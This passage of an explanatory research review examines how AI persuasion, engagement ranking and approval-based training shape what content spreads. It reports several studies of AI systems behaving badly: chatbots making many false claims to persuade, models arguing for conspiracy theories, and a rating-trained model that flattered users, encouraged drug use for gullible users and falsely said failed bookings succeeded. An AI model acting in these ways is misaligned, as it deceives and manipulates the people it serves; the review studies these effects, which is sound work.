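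The researchers also looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Chatbots using these combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while those in the average condition made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. People talking to the most persuasive chatbots would therefore hear roughly seven false claims and 15 true ones, compared with about one false claim and five true ones in the average condition.

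Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that these chatbots' false claims were a byproduct of making so many claims, rather than what made them persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the other conditions, more false claims weren't associated with more persuasion either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

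A false claim may persuade as well as a true one. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners could also barely tell when their partner was making things up. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied. Rewarding a model for changing beliefs therefore does little to encourage either lying or fact-checking.

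### When the conclusion itself is false

A persuader can find true facts to support either side of most political issues, but this is harder with a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. These effects did not differ significantly in size.

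The researchers then told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief about as much (11.0 points), but when arguing for the theory it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was about a third smaller than without the instruction. So false claims do seem to help when the conclusion is false, presumably because there isn't enough good evidence for it.

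The remaining 4.6 points show that a model can mislead people using mostly true statements. For example, it could promote the theory that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals by describing real secret government experiments without explaining what the trails behind aircraft are. A fact-checker would rate each claim as accurate.

According to Nature Asia, the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments spread inaccuracies even when told to be truthful, and those supporting right-wing candidates were less accurate in all three countries.

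### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier comparisons between people and language models had mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness. The 2026 contest by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used newer models, gave them the information prompt and compared them with much more skilled and motivated people. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

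| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 4.1 |

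The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also reduced the claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

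This is good evidence that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims made the difference, because the limits also changed several other things. A 55-word reply has less room to explain a claim, answer an objection or acknowledge what the listener said. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower (out of 100) for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. But they also gave ratings six to seven points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt.

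Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI. The average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. On this scale, going from 12 claims to 24 counts as much as going from 24 to 48, so each additional claim matters less than the one before. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

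The coached debaters don't fit this pattern well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, so by the same logarithmic rule, making 12 claims should have given the limited AI an advantage of more than three points over the debaters. The debaters must have made up for having fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments.

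More claims might also persuade more for several reasons. Each claim could add a little to the case, or listeners could take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A persuader who makes more claims may also be more likely to hit on one that matters to the listener. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 46% with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²) and 85% with 37. The third explanation would also account for why additional claims have less and less effect. It would mean that most claims in a successful conversation did nothing, and that the claim that worked varied from person to person.

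### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2026 study, the follow-up came five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

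The follow-ups measured people's opinions, not their memory of the arguments. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, much as the judgment of triclosan lasted longer than nearly all of the facts in Moussaïd and colleagues' chains. Measuring opinions also doesn't show whether people repeat any of the claims to others.

### Do the classic content biases still matter?

Training a model to change beliefs seems to reward making many specific claims about the issue, whereas the classic content biases favor negative, social, counterintuitive or moralized content. Specific claims also survive retelling poorly, since exact figures are among the first details to be lost. The prompts closest to the classic biases were storytelling, which usually involves people, and moral reframing, and neither persuaded as well as the information prompt.

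The prompts were arguably crude tests of these appeals. A model that tries moral reframing has to guess a stranger's values from a few typed messages, and may guess badly. In deep canvassing, listening takes up much of a short conversation. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, so its stories may seem insincere. The experiments therefore show only that telling models to use these strategies doesn't make them more persuasive, and a better storyteller could still do well.

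The human persuaders' results provide some evidence against this objection. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and those who knew the most about an issue may have chosen facts, so the comparison may understate how persuasive stories are.

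A more serious objection is that a fact-checkable claim can also appeal to a classic bias. For example, the invented sentence "Last winter, 40 patients died in this hospital's corridors while managers hid the waiting times" contains checkable claims, but it is also negative, social and moralized. A measure of information density would score it the same way as a dry statement about the hospital's budget. If models mostly pick claims like the one about the patients, the classic biases could account for much of the models' persuasive effect.

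Models seem to use a lot of moral language when they argue. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analyzed arguments by people and by Claude 3 Opus from an experiment at Anthropic. The model's arguments scored 22% higher than the human ones on a count of moral language (12.1 versus 9.9). "Suffering" and "dignity" were much more common in the model's arguments, while people more often wrote "love" and "country". The model moralized more without being much more negative: language about harm, cheating and other wrongs made up about 28% of its moral language and 26% of people's, and the overall emotional tone was practically the same.

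This doesn't show that moral language persuades. The model's arguments were no more persuasive than the human ones, but they were harder to read, which could have canceled out a benefit from the moral language. They were also single written arguments from a model that hadn't been trained to change beliefs, and such training could increase or reduce the moral language. The objection does get some support from the arguments written when the prompt allowed the model to invent facts. Those contained more negative moral language than people's arguments but not significantly more positive moral language, possibly because a persuader who is free to make up evidence tends to make up accusations.

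The results on conspiracy theories suggest the opposite. These theories are full of threats, secret dealings and wrongdoing, yet arguing for them changed beliefs no more than arguing against them. If the classic biases had a large effect on belief, arguing for the theories should have changed beliefs more. However, the theories were nearly all false, and a lack of good evidence may have offset the appeal of the content. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they learned more new information from them, so the content may have had some advantage.

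An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the number of claims and varying what they are about. One chatbot might make ten accurate claims about people who suffered from a policy, and another ten equally accurate claims about its costs. Without such an experiment, we can reasonably conclude that the number of claims matters, but not that their subject is irrelevant.

### Changing what people do

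The advantage of facts may apply only to changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models encourage people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions about issues such as child poverty and facial recognition. In their second experiment, facts about the issue were the most effective of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition but the least effective for getting people to sign it. Facts raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. A prompt that used empathy and moral outrage also produced more signatures than facts, though the differences between most of the strategies were small.

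Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who had. People who already agree don't need many more reasons, but they may need prompting to act. Similarly, moral-emotional language on Twitter spread best among people on the author's side.

Facts about the action itself may still help. In the 2026 contest, one model told people what their donations to the charity Save the Children would achieve, and they gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional canvassers. That experiment didn't compare prompts, so the model might have raised just as much with stories about individual children.

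## Optimizing for attention, approval and competition

Because changes in belief are hard to observe, companies may instead score a message by whether it beat a rival message, whether people clicked, shared or replied, or whether users gave it a thumbs-up. Training a model on one of these scores could favor different content than training it on belief change would.

### Competing for an audience

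El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win three kinds of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products sold on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities and life stories, who each commented on both messages before choosing one. El and Zou used the results to train the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before that message. The text feedback method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn why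 a message had won.

Training helped only a little. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests against its untrained version, and Llama won 54.9% of election contests and 55.9% of sales contests. Qwen hardly improved at sales, winning 50.5%.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check about a thousand new messages per task for problems. They call these checks probes. The table shows the percentage of messages in which the probes found each problem.

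| Problem | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product (sales) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
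| Encouraging unsafe behavior (social media) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The best-known result from this experiment is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competition left the two models at similar levels.

Some of the other relative increases come from very few messages. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40% with text feedback, from about nine pitches to 13. Since Qwen hardly got better at selling, it is doubtful that the audience's preferences caused even this small increase.

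The probes also make mistakes. In a check of 20 messages per probe, four of the probes agreed with human judges on 18 messages each, and the probe for unsafe encouragement agreed on 16. That is fairly good, but when a problem appears in only 1% or 2% of messages, even a small rate of false alarms could account for many of the cases a probe flags.

El and Zou repeated the training with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased again. On average, election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Social media disinformation increased in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. The increase in populist rhetoric is the most reliable result because it occurred with both models, both training methods and both audiences.

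Only the sales task was tested on people. They preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted what makes a pitch appealing, but little evidence of whether real voters would choose the populist statements or real readers would choose posts with false details. The simulated audience saw only the two messages and had no article to check them against, whereas some real readers would notice a mistake.

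### Populism and inflated death tolls

Under the probe's definition, populist rhetoric sets ordinary people against a corrupt or dangerous enemy, which makes it both negative and moralized. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without mentioning any threat to it. After training, the model described the candidate as standing up to the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution," which adds an enemy and accuses it of endangering the Constitution.

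The audience's preference for such statements seems to have been fairly weak. Suppose a share *p* of the untrained model's drafts is populist, and a populist draft beats a non-populist one with probability *w*. When the audience chooses between two drafts, the populist share of the winners is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are populist, and the second covers mixed pairs. If populist drafts always won, Qwen's share would rise from 27% to 46%. At the observed 30%, a populist draft would have won only about 58% of mixed pairs (*w* ≈ 0.58). The true figure may be higher, because some candidates' biographies probably lead to two populist drafts, which leaves fewer mixed pairs.

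By the same formula, if posts with disinformation had won every mixed pair, their share would have risen from 1.66% to at most 3.3%. But Qwen reached 4.0% with one method and 4.8% with the other, so it probably did more than reproduce the mix of content in the winning drafts.

One of El and Zou's examples suggests an explanation. An article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model wrote that the explosion had injured many and gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave 78 deaths and 180 injuries, and after text feedback it gave 80 deaths. The audience may have preferred specific posts, and a small model that gives more details will sometimes get them wrong. In sales, training also led a model to describe a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Hackenburg and colleagues'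 most persuasive chatbots also made more claims and got more of them wrong.

The rise in disinformation is weak evidence that competition favors negative or threatening content. An inflated death toll is more alarming than the true one, so a bias toward such content could also have contributed. But two extra deaths hardly change the tone of a post about a massacre, and all three versions were about the same bombing. The probes tested for false information and didn't measure how negative or frightening the posts were.

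Training can only favor what a model sometimes writes, but models can readily produce this kind of rhetoric. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda on a range of subjects. A program trained to detect propaganda found it in 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 and in 77% of those by Llama 3.1. The models often used name-calling, emotionally loaded words, and appeals to fear and national or group pride. Because they were instructed to write propaganda, the study doesn't show what they would write under competition.

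### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media feeds provide much better evidence about real audiences. People write the posts, and an algorithm selects those it predicts will get clicks, likes or replies. A chronological feed is a useful baseline because it shows what people posted and passed on without that selection.

In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, ranking by engagement increased the anger that tweets expressed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary). Sadness and anxiety rose only about half as much, by 0.22 and 0.23. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.75. Ranking by engagement therefore seems to favor outrage more than bad news or warnings in general, which fits Robertson and colleagues' finding that fearful words reduced clicks on headlines.

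A more recent experiment used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a team led by William Brady, who also led the original study of moral contagion, randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. A feed ranked by predicted engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers built the algorithm themselves, so they knew what it was optimizing. In the earlier study, nobody outside Twitter could be certain of that.

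Angry posts may do well partly because they tend to be about politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that favored political posts, hostile or not, would still show users more hostility, because about a third of the political posts in the feeds studied were hostile. The topic can't be the whole explanation, though, because Twitter's algorithm also selected angrier tweets from among the political ones.

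### Does engagement depend on hostility?

If hostile posts keep people engaged, removing them should reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues tested this with a browser extension that reordered X users' feeds for a week. For some of the 1,256 participants, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far enough down to cut their exposure to them by 91%. These participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale.

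The effect on engagement was small. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. According to ScienceBlog, the version later published in *Science* found that participants with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on the platform and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that followed 9,386 people for six months. Five alternative rankings added or promoted content such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans, and one of them also demoted toxic posts. On average, these rankings reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. A platform could therefore show much less divisive content with little reduction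 in the time people spend on it.

These results are compatible with the finding that engagement ranking favors anger. People who see fewer angry posts may read other posts instead, so their total time hardly changes. But a ranking algorithm compares individual posts, so it will still put the angry one on top if people are slightly more likely to respond to it. A model rewarded for the engagement each message gets would have the same incentive.

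Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 X users, whose feeds tended to amplify posts that clashed with their own values. Replies made up less than 7% of interactions, but the algorithm gave them far more weight than likes, so it can reward a post for infuriating people.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest source of such posts. He said that X had since changed it to favor replies to friends and that this had greatly reduced the problem, but the study's data came from before the change. If he is right, X had much less anger while still rewarding replies, so outrage would not be an unavoidable result of optimizing for engagement.

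People's approval of individual posts gives yet another ranking. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the selected tweets were happier and less hostile. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users seem to have objected more to attacks on their own side than to hostility in general.

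### Models that write for clicks

A feed can only select from what people have written, while a language model can write new text to fit the score. No published study seems to have measured whether training a model on clicks or shares makes its headlines or posts more negative, frightening or moralized. Meta trained its ad-writing model on real clicks, and the side effect its developers described was excessive length.

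Prompting experiments don't fill this gap. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to turn neutral news headlines into clickbait with up to three techniques, such as curiosity, exaggeration and emotional triggers. The rewritten headlines presumably became more emotional, but only because the prompt asked for that. Training a model on clicks might instead favor curiosity over fear, or a plain description of the story over either.

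Robertson and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on clicks would have made Upworthy's headlines slightly sadder and less joyful. Experiments on other news platforms suggest that it would have had no consistent effect on tone. The result therefore probably depends on a company's readers.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Chatbot companies can also use people's ratings of answers. These ratings tend to encourage sycophancy, which includes praising poor work, approving of bad plans and agreeing with false beliefs.

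OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed questionable decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

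OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of ratings in isolation, though with simulated users. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked.

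The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds in four kinds of conversation:

- When users wanted support for drug use, violence or theft, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users expressed a political opinion, it agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.
- When a booking failed because of a technical error, it said that the booking had succeeded, avoided the subject or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

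Most of this is a bias away from threatening content. Warnings about smoking and news of a failed booking are unwelcome, so the model stopped mentioning them. In these conversations, the reward for approval favored reassurance even when a warning would have been more useful.

The booking task also produced an exception. In one conversation, the model's reply was mildly negative, questioning whether the user really wanted to go to New York "with this weather," which helped it avoid disclosing the error. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false statements about bookings stopped, but replies discouraging the user became more common. Optimizing for approval therefore penalizes only the negative statements that lower the model's rating.

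Williams and colleagues had designed these simulated users to reward bad behavior, but many real people would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged them to use drugs. The researchers therefore tried a version of the first task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of them as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and encouraged them while giving the others sensible advice.

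This seriously complicates measuring content biases by averages. The covariance between a feature and the score can differ between kinds of user, and a model that can tell users apart can respond to each covariance separately. If a model that never encouraged drug use began always encouraging it with 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed this kind of change.

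### Agreement and certainty

In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues had participants discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. The agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased.

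Part of the mechanism resembles persuasion by information density. Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbots' one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot that only flattered its users might therefore get good ratings without changing their opinions much.

Also in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments, with 1,604 people, on chatbot advice about conflicts with others. People who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated this advice as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so a developer collecting ratings would reward sycophancy.

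Reassuring the user can mean blaming someone else. A person who complains about a selfish roommate may like an answer that agrees the roommate is selfish. Such an answer is negative, social and moralized. OpenAI said that its withdrawn update had fueled people's anger and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering them. The tone of a sycophantic answer therefore depends on what the user already feels. An anxious person who wants comfort may be told that everything is fine, and an angry person that their anger is justified.

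### Which biases each score rewards

| Score | Content it seems to reward | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a rival message | Populist rhetoric that blames an enemy | Moderate: consistent across two models, but only with simulated voters |
| Beating a rival message | False or exaggerated details | Weak: varies with the model and audience, and the absolute rates are mostly low |
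| Engagement | Outrage and hostility, more than sadness or anxiety | Strong for feeds that select people's posts, but largely untested for models that write |
| Approval | Agreement, and silence about unwelcome facts | Strong that people prefer agreement; moderate that training on ratings increases it |

Moralized content is the only kind that all three scores can reward. An accusation against the reader's opponents may win votes, replies and approval, but an accusation against the reader may win only replies. There is much less evidence that the scores reward threatening content. Engagement ranking increased anxiety less than anger, and approval often rewarded a model for leaving out warnings.

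Almost no evidence exists on the other classic biases. None of these experiments counted social information as such, or counterintuitive ideas. A model trained for clicks might write more gossip or ghost stories, and their measures would not have detected it.

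## Whether the shift spreads from person to person

The persuasion experiments followed only the first listener. A belief spreads further only if that listener tells other people and convinces some of them. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, although much of politics involves people persuading each other. According to Washington University in St. Louis, roughly a third of Americans learn about politics from conversations and social media rather than directly from the news.

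Let *R* be the number of people each convinced person goes on to convince. Someone who tells five friends, with an 8% chance of convincing each, has an *R* of 0.4. If *R* is below 1, each person a chatbot convinces leads to an average total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

convinced people, including the first. That is about 1.7 if *R* is 0.4. Suppose a more alarming version of the same claim convinces 16% of friends instead of 8%. Its *R* is 0.8 and its total is 5, so doubling the chance of convincing a friend triples the number of believers. If 20% of the people the chatbot convinced started with the alarming version, 43% of all believers would end up with it.

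These numbers are invented, and none of the persuasion experiments measured *R*. Real retellings probably also become less convincing at each step, so the formula may overstate how far a claim spreads.

### What people would post after talking to a chatbot

The closest evidence comes from the last of Costello and colleagues' four experiments on conspiracy theories. Before and after talking to a model, 1,272 Americans wrote a social media post about a theory they were unsure of and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers used language models to classify whether each post supported the theory. They counted a supportive post as public support if its author rated the chance of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

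The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share who would post support (percentage points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 (not significant) | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 (not significant) | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | No clear change | 89% |
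| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it. The other three models changed beliefs a lot but posts much less. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post support for it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. This difference between arguing for and against a theory remained even among people whose own belief hadn't moved toward the model's position.

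Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This seems plausible, and it counts against a simple version of the content-bias account, in which people eagerly pass on accusations of secret wrongdoing.

However, nobody else read the posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have convinced anyone. The researchers also scored only which side each post took, and a post against a conspiracy theory can still be full of contempt for the people who believe it.

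### What would survive of a dense argument

The most persuasive chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could repeat. *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone*, a 2018 study, found that people passed on less political information, and distorted it more, as chains grew longer. In a similar experiment, the political scientist Taylor Carlson followed information from official reports to news outlets to other people. In *Through the Grapevine* (2019), Carlson then had some people read a news article and others read someone's message about it.

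According to Carlson's summary for LSE (2019), the messages were shorter, less precise and more slanted toward the writer's preferences. People generally learned less from them than from the news, except when the writer knew more about politics than the reader and belonged to the same party.

People may want to repeat a chatbot's evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, participants who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. But they may remember only that the evidence was good, just as people in the triclosan chains lost most of the facts while keeping the verdict.

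None of these chains started with an AI's argument, so what follows is an inference from them. A person convinced by a dense argument will probably pass on its conclusion and perhaps one or two details. Those details are more likely to be negative or about people than details picked at random, and the person may moralize them if the listener already agrees.

A longer argument also gives people who retell it more claims to choose from. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being about a patient who died and is otherwise about budgets. Suppose also that people repeat only one claim, and choose one about a death if they heard any. The chance that they repeat a claim about a death is 41% after an argument with five claims (1 − 0.9⁵) and 90% after one with 22. The AI could therefore amplify negative content by making more claims, even if its argument was no more negative than a person's.

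Real people are less single-minded than this, and some would repeat only the conclusion. Their listeners would then hear none of the many facts that give the AI its main advantage.

An experiment could test whether the shift spreads by randomly assigning people to discuss an issue with a human persuader, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot optimized to change beliefs. A few days later, each participant would meet a friend, who would later meet another friend. The researchers would record whether the issue came up, which claims people repeated and whether each new listener's opinion changed. They would not tell participants to discuss the issue, because people may rarely bring it up unprompted. Comparing the two chatbots would show what the optimization added, and the human persuader would be the baseline for measuring amplification.

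### The machine-culture argument

Ideas from machines can spread among people in some circumstances. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI is changing all three parts of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. Machines produce new ideas, pass on existing ones, and influence which ideas people see and adopt.

Their best example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's ideas and also developed moves that resembled neither its play nor earlier human play.

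Chatbots act somewhat like teachers and may pass on the biases in their training text. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people and machines have different biases, so a machine may preserve something people would forget, or the two together may lose more than either would alone. For example, if people drop the exact figures from a message and a model drops the disgusting details, a mixed chain may lose both.

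Selection includes the algorithms that rank posts and the human ratings developers use to train chatbots. The paper warns that training on these ratings could spread "highly believable myths", because raters would score highly whatever sounds right to them. But this is one of several tentative conjectures in the paper, which offers no evidence that it has happened.

A more recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), places this argument alongside one by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. The comparison with printing shows a limitation of asking only about *R*. If one model convinces a million people directly and *R* is 0.1, retelling adds only about 110,000 more. A content bias in the model's own messages would then matter much more than anything that happened to those messages in retelling.

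### Chains that mix people and machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would keep a machine's idea after the machine was gone. Their 1,155 participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. In five minutes of practice, people could try six networks, while the machines could try 1,000.

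Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and another 15 were entirely human. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine.

In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In the populations that mixed people and machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and nine of the 15 populations kept the strategy to the end. In the other six, people learned it at first but later generations lost it.

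*How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) summarizes three conditions the researchers consider necessary for an AI's strategy to contribute to human culture. The strategy must be hard for people to discover, easy enough to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. The institute's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment in which people imitated an AI's better solution, but later learners didn't adopt it.

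Political beliefs usually fail the third condition, because nobody can look up a belief's score. In Brinkmann and colleagues' simulation, the machines' lasting effect disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can preserve useful ideas from machines, but it provides little evidence about unsupported claims. It also shows a context bias (a preference for copying successful players) rather than a content bias.

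In another kind of mixed chain, people and models take turns working on a story. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had a series of contributors plan, write, review and revise short stories. In all-human chains, 14% of the changes dropped a story element and 8% transformed one. When AI contributors weren't adding something new, they mostly paraphrased (44%) or elaborated (10%). When a person wrote the plan and the AI did the rest, the stories were more varied than all-AI stories, and the extra variety lasted through the AI's revisions.

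This suggests that a model in the middle of a chain could help preserve whatever a person put in, including a vivid accusation. But the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and the contributors could all see the text they were revising. A model told to pass on only the important parts, as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, would preserve much less.

### A small bias that grew

The clearest demonstration of amplification comes from an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Similarly, retellers in Bebbington and colleagues' chains turned ambiguous events into bad ones.

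The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. Fifty new people did the same task, but after each answer they saw the program's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose gradually from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people instead of the program. The people who learned from the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and participants who then saw these people's answers showed no significant increase in bias. The relay experiments lacked this kind of human baseline.

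The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53% of otherwise random answers are "sad". A program that guesses "sad" 53% of the time will match them in 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%, of cases. One that always guesses "sad" will match 53%, so training for accuracy favors always guessing "sad". When the researchers trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it classified every group as sad, but it didn't exaggerate at all when they trained it on correct answers with the same bias.

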